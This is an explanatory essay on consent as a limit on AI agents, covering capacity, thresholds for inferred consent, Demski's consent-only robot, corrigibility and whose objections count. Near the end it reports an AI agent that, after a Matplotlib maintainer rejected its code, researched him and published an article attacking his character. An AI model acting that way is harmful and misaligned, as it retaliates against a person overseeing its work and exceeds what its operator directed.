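# Consent as a limit on what AI systems may do, and the protection of children and intoxicated users

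## What is consent, and when is it valid?

Consent is permission for someone to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. If Ana takes her neighbour's car for the afternoon without asking, she wrongs the neighbour, even if she returns it clean and with a full tank. If the neighbour had said she could take it, the same drive would not have wronged the neighbour, who would have released Ana from her duty to leave the car alone. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (Healey, 2022) describes consent in this way, as release from the duty that other people normally have not to touch us, use our property or access our private information.

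The release covers only that one duty. If Ana is too tired to drive safely, the neighbour's permission does not release her from her duty to other people on the road. Some acts that affect people do not require their consent at all. A baker who opens a shop opposite another baker's may take half of the other's customers without wronging him. Consent also differs from a promise, although people often give both at once. A promise binds the person who makes it. Consent gives the person who receives it a freedom that the giver can ordinarily take back.

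These old questions now arise for AI agents, which are programs that take a goal from a user and carry out steps towards it, such as sending messages, booking rooms, editing shared files or spending money, often without the user approving each one. Those steps can affect people who never chose to deal with the program. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, gives the example of an app that posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Even if Alice is happy with the post, it makes more of her friends' lives public. The friends are affected parties, a term that covers anyone whose body, property, privacy or interests an action changes, whether or not they use the system. Singh argues that, ideally, anyone whom an action harms or might harm should consent to it. Alice's own consent may also be in doubt if she is a child or has been drinking.

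### Capacity, information, voluntariness

Philosophers and lawyers call consent valid when it releases someone from a duty they would otherwise have. A man who hands over his wallet at knifepoint has agreed, in a sense, but his agreement does not release the robber from the duty not to take it. The conditions that philosophers and lawyers have worked out for valid consent come mostly from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, by Hawkins and Charland (2020), gives the checklist that many health professionals use: the patient has the capacity to decide, someone has disclosed the relevant information, the patient has understood it, and the patient chooses voluntarily. Disclosure and understanding belong together, so the checklist amounts to three conditions.

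Each condition can fail in the example of the neighbour's car. If the neighbour has dementia and mistakes Ana for her late sister, she lacks capacity. If Ana doesn't tell her that she plans to race the car, the neighbour has agreed to a different use of it. If Ana's brother has just threatened to break the neighbour's windows, her agreement is not voluntary.

Singh adds several conditions for software: other people must be able to observe the consent, the consenter must be paying attention, she must meet legal criteria such as a minimum age, and the person asking must neither mislead her nor have power over her. Attention should be a separate condition because someone who taps "accept" while running for a train may have full capacity and all the information on her screen, and still not have considered the matter.

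The consent that most people give in everyday computing fails several of these conditions. It follows a doctrine called notice and choice, which Singh traces to Alan Westin's 1967 work on privacy. Under this doctrine, companies tell people what information they collect and what they do with it, then ask them to agree. Singh reports that users cannot work out how companies will combine and pass on their data, and cannot negotiate the terms, so they agree to whatever is on offer. Very few of the agreements a company has on record may therefore count as valid consent.

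Valid consent permits only a particular act by a particular person, usually for a particular purpose and time. The neighbour who lent Ana the car for the afternoon did not agree to let Ana's brother use it or to let Ana keep it for the weekend. Friends who agreed to appear in Alice's holiday album have not agreed to appear on a public page, and a friend who agreed to one posting last year has not necessarily agreed to another.

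Withdrawing consent affects only what happens afterwards. When the neighbour rings to say she wants the car back, Ana must bring it home, but her earlier driving does not become theft. A patient can withdraw consent during an operation, and the surgeon must then stop as soon as it is safe. Withdrawal achieves less when an act cannot be undone. Once strangers have copied a photograph, the friend who changes her mind can stop further postings but little else. Anyone who asks for consent to something irreversible must therefore include that fact in the information they give.

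### Express, inferred, presumed and hypothetical consent

Express consent is stated in words or by a gesture with a settled meaning, such as a signature or a nod in answer to a question. Inferred consent is what an observer concludes from context and conduct. If a patient silently rolls up his sleeve and holds out his arm to a nurse with a syringe, she can infer that he consents to the injection. She could be wrong, because he may think she only wants to take his blood pressure.

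Presumed consent requires no action by the person. Under an opt-out system of organ donation, officials treat adults as donors unless they have registered a refusal. Many of these adults would agree if asked, some would not, and a good number have never heard of the register. Hypothetical consent is a claim about what a person would say if they could be asked. A surgeon relies on it when operating on an unconscious accident victim. The emergency and a guess at the victim's wishes may well justify the operation, but she has not given permission.

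The difference matters because it is easy to slide from one kind of consent to the next, from "she agreed" to "she would not mind" to "most people would not mind". An agent that knows a user's habits well will often correctly predict what the user would say, but that is still different from the user having said it.

The slide does the most damage when someone is silent. Singh recalls the oldest dispute of this sort, over John Locke's claim that people who live in a country tacitly consent to its government. Hanna Pitkin objected in the 1960s that if residence alone counts as consent, people live under exactly the same rule whether or not they consent, so the word no longer distinguishes anything. Nor does the friend's failure to answer a message about the photograph count as consent. She may have been asleep, never seen the message, thought it too trivial to answer, or been too embarrassed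 to refuse.

Silence is neither a yes nor a no unless people have agreed beforehand on what it means. For example, the chair of a meeting may say that the minutes will stand unless somebody objects, when everyone present has read them and is free to speak. Without such an agreement, a rule that requires consent forbids acting on a silent person, while a rule that requires only that nobody objects permits it.

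### A state of mind or a message?

Suppose the friend wanted the picture posted but never said so. Philosophers disagree about whether she has consented, and Healey divides them into two camps. One camp takes consent to be a mental state or a mental act. Its members appeal to autonomy, a person's control over her own life. They argue that if consent matters because it is an exercise of the will, then willing should be enough. Kimberly Ferzan, whom Healey quotes, holds that a person can let someone across a boundary just by choosing to, and that "No expression is needed." Heidi Hurd argues similarly.

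The other camp holds that consent requires communication. Renée Bolinger, in an argument that Healey sets out and largely accepts, imagines a world in which an operation is permissible only if the patient has a stable inner desire for it. Arnold wants surgery that would improve his life, but Beth, the surgeon, cannot see into his mind. He may be wrong about what he wants, he may change his mind once she starts, or he may be lying so that he can claim compensation afterwards. A conscientious Beth might well refuse to take that risk, and Arnold would go without his operation. If recognised words and gestures themselves give the permission, Beth can rely on them, and Arnold bears the risk of agreeing carelessly.

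Healey has a further reason, which does not depend on how things turn out. He imagines a woman, Mary, who can raise a physical barrier by an act of will whenever her husband Ted tries to touch her against her wishes. Mary has complete control over what happens to her body, but something is badly wrong with the marriage, because Ted does not treat her consent as a reason for or against anything. Healey thinks the couple lack a shared understanding that each is guided by the other's consent. Two people can have that understanding only if consent is open, so he suggests that both must be able to observe an act of consent, and both must know that they can. He makes this claim about friendship and sex, thinks it may extend to a patient and a surgeon, and allows that business between strangers may work differently.

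There are difficult cases for both views. When a woman wakes her partner of many years with a welcome kiss, the lack of a prior signal hardly makes it a wrong, which favours the mental view. A harder case for that view is a man who presses on with a woman he has just met, without any sign from her, and happens to have guessed her wishes correctly. Singh reports that Larry Alexander separates wrongdoing (acting without the other person's actual mental consent) from culpability (acting without believing that the consent exists). By this account, the man is culpable but has wronged nobody, which many people will find hard to accept.

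Some philosophers have concluded that consent can be either a state of mind or an expression of it, because there are two ways to wrong a person: doing something to her that she does not want, and taking an unjustified risk about what she wants. Someone who acts when she is willing avoids the first wrong, and avoids the second as well if she has said so. This seems the better account. It explains why long-married couples need fewer words than strangers do, since years of acquaintance have already lowered the risk. It also suggests that an AI agent dealing with a person for the first time should require clear outward signs of consent, since it has nothing else to go on.

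### The four abilities

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Doctors once treated it as a general trait that a patient had or lacked, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they no longer do, because decisions differ in difficulty and people's abilities vary from hour to hour. A drug may leave a patient confused after each dose and clear-headed before the next. Alcohol can also change a person's capacity over an evening. A general test of orientation, such as asking a patient where she is and having her count down from 100 in sevens, therefore does not settle whether she can decide about her own operation. A diagnosis or an odd choice does not settle it either. Most theorists hold that a man on long-term dialysis who can no longer bear his life can have full capacity to refuse further treatment, even though he will die without it.

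The most influential account is that of Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, who break capacity into four abilities.

Expressing a choice is the simplest of the abilities that consent requires. A patient with locked-in syndrome may understand everything and reach a decision, but if she cannot speak or blink, nobody can learn what she decided. Assessors can easily mistake difficulty communicating for difficulty thinking. *Informed Consent in Patients with Aphasia*, a review of research on people who have lost language through brain damage, found limited evidence that adapted ways of communicating keep assessors from underestimating these patients' abilities.

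Understanding means grasping the relevant facts. Appreciation also requires the person to believe that the facts apply to her. The standard illustration is an elderly woman with gangrene in both feet. She could repeat her surgeons' warning that she might die unless they amputated, but then she talked about what she would do when her feet had healed. She understood the warning but did not appreciate that it applied to her. A Christian Scientist who thinks that only prayer will heal her also rejects what the doctor says, but she does so because of religious doctrine, not because she has lost touch with reality. Assessors have to distinguish between these two cases.

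Reasoning is the ability to weigh risks and benefits and to draw conclusions from one's beliefs. Writers on capacity deliberately leave it somewhat vague, because any demanding standard would disqualify a large part of the adult population, and a theory that implies most ordinary adults cannot decide for themselves is mistaken. Appreciation raises much the same problem if it includes a vivid sense of what each outcome would feel like, since psychologists have found that most people predict their own future feelings badly.

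Grisso, Appelbaum and a colleague published the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) in 1997 to measure the four abilities. In this semi-structured interview, the clinician explains the patient's condition and the proposed treatment, asks her to put the explanation in her own words, asks whether she thinks it applies to her, and has her talk through her choice. The clinician scores each ability separately, but there is no pass mark, so deciding whether the patient has capacity remains a matter of judgement. A related version, the MacCAT-CR, measures the same abilities in people whom researchers want to enrol in a clinical study. Researchers have also used tools from this family with children. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* reviewed 30 publications on the two disorders, in which the MacCAT-T was the most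 common method.

The MacCAT-T is generally agreed to measure the four abilities well, but those abilities may not be enough for valid consent. Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia nervosa, who scored about as well on the MacCAT-T as healthy people. But the women said that being thin mattered more to them than family, education or life itself, and most of them intended to keep losing weight. Tan's group suggested that such values are "pathological" because the illness produces them. This is a natural suggestion, but it is hard to defend. Doctors define anorexia partly by the desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia causes the desire explains little. And if the value alone were disqualifying, every patient with the diagnosis would lose the right to refuse treatment. Severe depression raises a similar worry, since a depressed patient can understand a risk perfectly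 and not care about it. An interview that tests thinking will miss a good deal about what a patient values.

### Does the standard rise with the risk?

The ability to make decisions comes in degrees, but a person either may decide for herself or may not, so someone has to set a threshold. *Deciding for Others* (Buchanan and Brock, 1986) argues that the threshold should rise with the stakes. A patient choosing between two similar antibiotics needs little ability, while one refusing treatment that would save her life needs a lot. English judges have said much the same: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

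The argument starts from two mistakes an assessor can make. She can override someone who was able to decide, or she can let someone who was unable to decide suffer the consequences. The second mistake becomes worse as the danger grows. For example, suppose that wrongly honouring a refusal is nine times as bad as wrongly overriding it, and let *p* be the chance that the patient lacks capacity. To minimise expected harm, the assessor should honour the refusal only if 9*p* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is below one in ten. If the two mistakes were equally bad, she should honour it whenever *p* is below one in two.

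But this sum shows only that the assessor should be more certain of the patient's ability when the stakes are high, not that the patient must have more ability. The literature is divided on this point. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 books and articles and counted 22 in favour of raising the required level of ability with the risk, 12 in favour of raising only the required evidence, and 7 that accepted neither.

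The best-known objection, found in 11 of those works, is that if the threshold for competence moves with the stakes, a person can count as able to accept a treatment but unable to refuse it. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990) argues that accepting and refusing are the same kind of decision, and that a patient who can make one can make the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the patient to a student cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times in ten. Her skill is the same whether failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing her place at chef school.

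Buchanan and Brock accept the odd result that a patient can be capable of consenting to a treatment but not of refusing it. They reply that a threshold for capacity has to balance people's freedom against their welfare, not only measure their skill, and that the balance changes when one answer is far more dangerous than the other. Brock added that consenting and refusing rest on different reasoning, since they end in different choices. That is less persuasive, because anyone who weighs a treatment properly has to consider both answers. Govert den Hartogh has a neater reply. A refusal may give the doctor reason to look into a patient's capacity when an acceptance would not, but whatever she finds applies to both answers. This keeps the common-sense link between danger and scrutiny and avoids the paradox, but it leaves the capacity of patients who agree unchecked. Mark Wicclair had warned of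 a related danger in letting the threshold vary with risk, that patients who go along with their doctors would pass as capable whatever their mental state.

The disagreement is partly about what "capacity" means. In Berens and Kim's sample, all 12 works that use it to settle both a patient's abilities and her authority to decide support a threshold that varies with the risk of the choice, while none of the 9 that define capacity purely by what goes on inside the person do. Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, would abandon the concept. Clinicians still use a threshold that varies with risk. A psychiatrist in *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study, described a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder whom another assessor had found unable to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people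 had thought, and with the risk lower, the psychiatrist judged that she did have capacity.

A hospital patient usually takes the greater risk by refusing treatment, because the doctor has recommended something that will probably help. A user of an AI agent often takes the greater risk by going ahead. If he tells the agent to send his savings to a stranger, then on Buchanan and Brock's view he needs more capacity to confirm the payment than to cancel it.

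When a person is found to lack capacity, someone else, usually a relative, makes the final decision, but the person's wishes still matter. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can no longer follow the facts of a treatment decision but still care about things, and that those around them should help them pursue what they care about now.

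## What would a system do if it acted only with consent?

In a 2019 post called *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?*, Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), imagined a machine that did nothing to anyone without valid consent. He was looking for an alternative to value learning, in which an AI system works out what people value and then brings about as much of it as possible. Demski thought that people often help one another in a more modest way, by doing only what the other person has agreed to.

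### Two golems and a robot

Demski starts from a thought experiment about a golem, the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. The suffering golem is always in pain, yet it says it wants to go on living. Someone who thinks morality is about reducing pain should kill it, while someone who thinks morality is about giving others what they want should let it live. Andrew Forrester, who discussed the case with Demski, also opposed killing it, but because he thought the decision was none of anyone else's business. One could perhaps leave the golem a convenient way to end its own life.

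The confused golem shows what is distinctive about Forrester's answer. It hates its existence and would rather die, but it cannot admit this to itself and believes that it loves life. With enough thought it might realize the truth, though not for a long time. If the golem's real preference is what counts, there is a case for killing it, but Forrester's reason still rules that out. A helper could talk to the golem about what it wants, but should not set out to convince it that it wants to die.

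One commenter objected that such cases are real, since some people in great and untreatable pain want to live, and it would be wrong to kill them. Another doubted that anyone in constant pain is of sound mind when deciding whether to live. But pain, like a diagnosis, is not enough by itself to show that a person is of unsound mind.

Demski turns Forrester's attitude into a design for a household robot. When the owner unpacks it, the robot sits still. It is there because she bought it, so anything that results from its sitting there results from her decision. It watches her, which she might not have agreed to, but it has to watch to learn what she consents to, and the box carried a prominent warning. If it concludes that she does not understand that it is watching, it may switch itself off. It carries out no commands until it is confident that she has read the instruction booklet and knows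 the basics of how it works.

The booklet advises her to begin by telling the robot that it may discuss her commands with her. Until she does, it cannot ask what she meant or warn her what a command would lead to, and it will often do nothing and give no reason. She can also invite it to talk about how they might work together. During that conversation, it may ask what she likes and where she struggles, and suggest ways to help. It still will not ask questions designed to draw out as much as possible about her life. Such questions might make it more useful, but she would not expect them from the invitation she gave. Even asking whether a topic is off limits can be an intrusion, so on some subjects the robot waits for her to speak first.

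This robot would be frustrating to live with, at least at first. But its restraint is useful because the robot couldn't stop its owner from switching it off unless she had understood and approved that consequence of one of her commands, and hardly anyone would approve it.

### Why not ask about everything?

Demski thinks that requiring the robot to get explicit permission for each thing it does, though simpler, is so impractical that it borders on meaningless. If the robot has learned that its owner takes cream in her coffee, it should pour the cream without asking. Otherwise it would also have to ask about lifting the jug and about every movement of its arm. People can also consent without words, in the right setting with just a glance, and a person under duress may say the right words without consenting.

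Many programmers already work under something close to step-by-step consent, because their AI agents ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's own figures, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), show that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans its programming agent proposes, which suggests that many people click through the small questions without thinking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. They cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

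Salerno and colleagues also want software to distinguish what an agent has permission to do from what its user intended. For example, a programmer might let an agent delete files in a temporary folder without intending it to delete the only copy of a report he saved there by mistake.

Demski grants that explicit consent leaves less room for misunderstanding. In a commenter's example, Alice tells her robot that she wants coffee in bed, and the robot asks whether it should pour the coffee in the bed. The question is silly, but asking it does less harm than making the mistake. Demski answers that the robot should need more confidence before it infers consent to something important, so in practice it would have to ask about anything that matters much. He admits that measuring importance creates its own safety problem.

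Software designers have tried many approaches between asking the user for permission and guessing her answer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) sorts the permission systems of AI agents by how much control they give the user. Some use her requests and their context to predict what she would allow, while others apply rules she has stated.

### What does the owner have to understand?

Consent also has to be informed, and nobody understands all the consequences of anything. In Demski's example, an owner sends her robot to buy bananas. Small disturbances can grow in the atmosphere, so the robot's walk to the shop will change which cities hurricanes later destroy. The owner doesn't know this, yet she has plainly consented to the errand. But suppose the robot finds a way of walking that will cause a series of severe hurricanes and, through them, an economic collapse. She has not consented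 to that, even though she told the robot to walk to the shop.

Both walks change the weather a great deal, so the amount of change cannot distinguish them. Demski compares this problem to the one facing impact measures, which are attempts to quantify how much an AI system's action changes the world so that designers can penalise large changes. A good impact measure should ignore hurricanes that an action merely reshuffles, but count them when the action foreseeably changes their overall effect on things that matter.

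In reply to a commenter, Demski roughly defined informed consent as wanting what the AI is going to do and understanding what will follow from it. He treats what the AI is going to do as a probability distribution over possible plans. For the errand, nearly all the probability is on ordinary ways of fetching bananas, and the owner has a fair idea of them. The hurricane walk has almost no probability, so her consent does not cover it.

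The owner still cannot know everything about even the ordinary walks, so the robot needs a way to tell which consequences she must know about. Doctors face the same question when they decide which risks to mention, and a common answer is that they should mention any that would affect the patient's decision. That test works well here, because the owner would call off the errand if she knew about the collapse but would not mind a change in the storms that nobody could predict. But the robot can apply the test only if it already has a good idea what she cares about, and finding that out is the hard part of value learning.

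### How sure must the system be?

A robot that infers consent will sometimes be wrong, so its designers need a rule for when to act. Let *p* be the probability that the person consents, *B* the gain from acting with her consent, and *H* the harm of acting without it. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. This is above zero when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

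If the harm equals the gain, the robot should act when consent is more likely than not. If the harm is 99 times the gain, the probability of consent must be above 0.99. The threshold might be near 0.5 for pouring the cream, but it should be 0.99 or higher for reading the owner's diary to find out what she would like for her birthday.

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar when a message seemed to propose a meeting. He assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants the service. His threshold reduces to the formula above when both values for not acting are zero.

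Horvitz also gave the program the option of asking, which produces two thresholds. When *p* is low the program does nothing, when it is high the program acts, and in between it asks. Suppose a question causes the user 1 unit of annoyance and always gets a true answer, and *B* and *H* are both 10. Asking is then worth 10*p* − 1, which beats doing nothing when *p* is above 0.1 and beats acting when *p* is below 0.9. So a program that would have acted whenever *p* was above 0.5 should now ask first unless *p* is at least 0.9. If *H* rises to 990, that upper threshold rises to about 0.999. This assumes that the user reads the question, and someone who has clicked "approve" fifty times that morning may not.

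This requires a decent estimate of *p*. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which pieces of their data an AI assistant could share in various situations. They then built a model to predict each person's decisions from that person's other decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1 percent of the time overall, and 92.8 percent of the time when it predicted that someone would permit the sharing. The second figure clears a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 on average but falls well short of 0.99. Keeping only the predictions in which the model reported high confidence raised accuracy to 94.4 percent, but those covered 25.9 percent of requests, and a user would have had to decide the rest herself.

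The figures are less impressive than they look. Participants had granted 5,244 of the 7,563 permissions, so a program that always guessed yes would have been right 69 percent of the time. The researchers tested the model only on answers of "always share" or "never share", which are probably easier to predict than less settled ones. The model predicted a yes for 15.2 percent of the requests that people had refused. At that rate, people who refuse more requests would have more of their refusals mistaken for consent.

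### Can a benefit outweigh the wrong?

The formula treats acting without consent as a finite harm, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose the harm, *H*, is 99. If the benefit, *B*, is 1, the robot can act only if the probability of consent is above 0.99, but if *B* is 9,801, the probability only has to be above 0.01. A surgeon who reasoned this way could operate on a patient who was almost certain to refuse, provided the operation would do her enough good if she did want it.

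The problem is worse when an action does good whether or not the person consents. Killing the suffering golem ends its pain either way. If the designers count that relief, they must subtract it from *H*, which becomes negative if the relief is greater than the wrong. The robot should then kill the golem even when certain that the golem objects, which is the result Forrester's answer was supposed to prevent.

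Perhaps it is a mistake to weigh respect and benefit on a single scale. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* distinguishes a morality of humanity, which promotes others' welfare, from a morality of respect, which limits what we may do to rational agents because they have authority over their own lives, even if they use it imprudently. If the morality of respect governs whether we may kill the golem, its refusal rules out killing it, however much pain its death would prevent.

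But if no benefit can ever make up for the wrong, *H* is in effect infinite and the threshold is 1. A machine is never completely certain that someone consents, so the robot would never pour the cream. A workable rule would set the required probability of consent by how serious the intrusion is, regardless of the benefit. The robot would need a probability of 0.99 to read the diary, whether it was looking for a birthday present or a lost share certificate. This seems closer than the formula to how decent people treat one another. The drawback is that a robot below that threshold would have to leave the diary shut even if reading it could save a town.

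*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* warns more broadly that machines that follow moral duties instead of weighing results might bring safety risks of their own. It argues that being moral and being safe are different aims for an AI system, and that safety should come first.

### When nobody answers

Under the consent rule, a system acts only if everyone relevantly affected consents. Demski saw that nobody could get all of humanity's consent to an errand, and suggested asking only the people an action has an impact on, though this raises other difficulties. The more permissive no-objection rule allows a system to act unless someone relevantly affected objects.

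| The affected person | Consent rule | No-objection rule |
|---|---|---|
| agrees | may act | may act |
| objects | may not act | may not act |
| is silent | may not act | may act |
| cannot be reached | may not act | may act |

Suppose a friend in Alice's holiday photograph has not answered the message about it. Alice's agent keeps the picture private under the consent rule, and if the friend would have been delighted to see it posted, she and Alice both lose a little. The agent posts it under the no-objection rule, and if the friend was asleep, she wakes up to find it public. The no-objection rule also rewards an agent for hiding its plans, since people can't object to plans they haven't heard of. That rule is tolerable only if people get notice, time to answer and an easy way to say no.

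A system that estimates probabilities could treat silence as evidence, but what silence shows depends on who tends to reply. Suppose that out of 100 friends, 70 would agree to a photograph and 30 would refuse. If 30 percent of the willing friends and 60 percent of the unwilling ones reply, 49 willing and 12 unwilling friends stay silent, so the probability that a silent friend is willing is 0.80. If refusing is awkward and only 10 percent of the unwilling friends reply, 27 of them stay silent and the probability falls to 0.64, which is lower than the 0.70 before anyone sent a message. In both cases a silent friend has not consented, and the probability only measures how big a risk the agent would be taking with that friend's privacy.

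Presumed consent applies the no-objection rule to a whole population. There is some case for an opt-out organ register, because officials cannot ask the dead. A commenter quoted to Demski a website notice under which continuing to browse counts as agreeing to cookies. The case for presuming consent is much weaker there, because the company could easily have asked visitors.

### The visitor on the kitchen floor

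Demski's robot can always sit still, which Demski counts as violating nobody's autonomy. Suppose a visitor who has never read the booklet collapses in the kitchen and cannot speak. Under the consent rule, the robot leaves him on the floor. Under the no-objection rule, it may call an ambulance, but it may also go through his pockets and photograph him, since he hasn't objected to that either. Both rules depend only on what he has said, and not on what will happen to him while he cannot speak.

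The formula has the same fault, because it sets the value of doing nothing at zero. If the visitor would want help and the robot does not give it, he suffers a loss, *L*. The robot should then act when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H* + *L*).

With *B* at 1 and *H* at 99, the threshold was 0.99. If *L* is 900, the threshold drops to about 0.1, and the chance that a man who has collapsed wants an ambulance is far higher than that. Horvitz had already described a milder case, noting that not acting may become worse for users in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for helping them.

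Medicine handles such cases with an emergency exception. In general, doctors may treat an unconscious patient without permission if waiting until he can decide would seriously endanger his life or health, if they cannot reach anyone with authority to decide for him, and if they know of no earlier refusal. They may do only what cannot wait, and the patient makes his own decisions again once he wakes up. For example, a surgeon who operates to stop internal bleeding should not also remove a harmless mole.

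Benefit alone does not justify this exception. If the visitor carries a signed card refusing blood transfusions, a doctor who finds it should not give him blood, even though it would help him. By the same reasoning, the robot should call the ambulance, tell the crew what it saw, and leave his wallet alone unless they need to know who he is. The robot can ask its owner in the first week what she would want if she collapsed, so that it does not have to guess.

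One commenter suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a machine should wait to help anyone who would eventually consent, and immediately help anyone who never would. Waiting makes sense for a visitor who has only fainted and can say in a minute whether he wants an ambulance. Another commenter asked what should happen if the help would stop being useful shortly before the person could agree to it. Someone bleeding to death is in that position. Helping immediately makes sense for a dog that will never agree to see a vet, but it would mean using force on a competent adult who would go on refusing. Demski suggests that other principles may apply to animals and small children, who cannot give informed consent.

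### Is consent just one more thing that people value?

A commenter asked why consent needs a special rule. The commenter argued that people value autonomy, so a system that learned human values properly would respect it for everyone who cared about it, and asked why it should be imposed on anyone who didn't. Demski replied by comparing consent to corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to let people correct it or switch it off. By the same argument, a perfect value learner would accept correction whenever people really wanted it to, but designers still have reason to build corrigibility in separately, in case the learning goes wrong.

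Demski thinks respect for autonomy is a similar safeguard. It requires people to understand what they are asking for, which guards against a system that grants requests too literally, like an evil genie. It also counts against manipulating what people want, since that usually involves fooling them. The commenter replied that people want corrigibility only as a means to other things, but probably also want autonomy for its own sake. The commenter then found a version of Demski's argument that still holds, which is that whatever autonomy is worth in itself, designers want it respected in case a value learner fails. Timing is also a problem, because a value learner might have to study people closely before finding out that some of them never wanted to be studied.

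Demski himself raised the harder objection. The robot must work out what a person believes to tell whether her consent is informed, and what she wants to tell whether she consents at all. People forget things, contradict themselves and act against their own plans, so their conduct is imperfect evidence of what they believe or want. Value learning faces the same difficulty, and Demski concedes that his proposal faces all of it and possibly more. He claims only that his proposal uses the same insights differently and should produce "less of a ruthless maximizer".

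Another commenter was more hopeful because consent is simpler than the whole of human values, so a system might learn it more easily. But the commenter also noticed that a somewhat corrigible system would have reason to become more so, since the people it serves would prefer that, while a system that somewhat respects consent has no similar reason to improve.

The proposal's benefit depends on how the robot fails. A value learner with a mistaken idea of what is good for someone will act on that idea. Demski's robot does nothing when it is unsure, and usually the only loss to its owner is that an errand doesn't get done. But if the robot is confidently wrong about what she agreed to, it will act on the mistake as a value learner would, so Demski wants learning methods that make unfounded confidence very unlikely.

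## Whose objection counts, and can one person block an action?

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, closed a request from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun to change some of the project's code. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing graphs, downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project accepts new code only when a human is involved and can show that they understand the change. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published an article of about 1,100 words attacking his character. He describes the incident on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

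The article attributed Shambaugh's decision to ego and fear of competition, claiming that he wanted to "protect his little fiefdom" (The Decoder, *An AI agent got its code rejected*). He actually made it because of the rule about humans and because he had set the task aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing the task up than he would have needed to do it himself. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify accepting the change from anyone.

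An anonymous person who claims to run the agent said they had neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that there was no agent at all. In each case, he had not used the agent, had agreed to nothing, and would certainly have objected. Any sensible rule will forbid that article, but it is harder to find one that also lets the agent publish accurate criticism of his decision, since he might have objected to that too.

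### What a universal veto would stop

Suppose an action affects *n* people, any of them can block it, and each objects with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The middle column of the table sets *q* at 1 percent. The consent rule is stricter because it also requires everyone to answer. The last column assumes that each person has a 95 percent chance of answering and, if they answer, a 99 percent chance of agreeing.

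| People affected | Nobody objects | Everyone answers and agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 54% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | practically zero |

If any one affected person could veto an action, an action that affects 1,000 people would have an even chance of going ahead only if each of them objected no more than about once in 1,400 times. Matplotlib has far more than 1,000 users, and almost any change to it will annoy one of them, so its maintainers could make hardly any changes under such a rule.

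Real objections are correlated. If the 1,000 people form ten groups whose members always object together, the chance that nobody objects rises to 90 percent. But a veto also gives people who don't much mind a reason to object, because they can ask for something in return for dropping the objection.

It is also hard to say who counts as affected. William D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* describes Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill's argument that almost any errand slightly changes when some couple conceives, and therefore which child they have. The errand then plays a part in whatever that child and its descendants suffer, so if causing harm is much worse than letting it happen, the safest course is to do almost nothing. D'Alessandro agrees with Charlotte Unruh's reply that the special objection to causing harm does not apply to behaviour that, judged beforehand,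 doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm. By this test, Demski's robot needs nobody's permission for the effect of its walk on the weather, because as far as anyone can tell the walk raises no one's risk of a hurricane. Users whose programs might break under a new version of Matplotlib still count as affected.

### Crossing a boundary

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes rights as a boundary around each person that others may not cross without consent, which offers a way to limit whose objections count. Someone who takes a neighbour's car without asking crosses that boundary, even if they return the car undamaged. A rival who takes half a baker's customers does not, so the baker's objection cannot stop the rival. An agent therefore cannot work out whose permission it needs from how much each person would lose.

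Nozick also asked why people should have to get permission if they pay for the damage afterwards. One of his answers was that if people could break arms as long as they paid, everyone would live in fear, and those whose arms were never broken would get no compensation for it. Another was that paying afterwards divides the gains unfairly. If Ana would give up to £100 for an afternoon with her neighbour's car, and the neighbour would accept anything above £20, they might settle on £60. If Ana simply takes the car and leaves £20, the neighbour is no worse off, but Ana has kept the whole gain. Nozick was readier to let people act without permission and compensate afterwards where nobody would fear the act and asking beforehand would be too burdensome. A delivery robot that occasionally clips a hedge might fall under that exception.

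Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has tried to describe boundaries in terms that a machine could use. In a series of posts begun in 2022, he counted cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders as boundaries because each limits how the outside can influence the inside. An AI system might detect a crossing by tracing causes and effects, without first learning a full moral system. But that wouldn't tell it everything it needs, because a surgeon with permission and an attacker with a knife both cut through skin, and the article about Shambaugh touched neither his body nor his computer.

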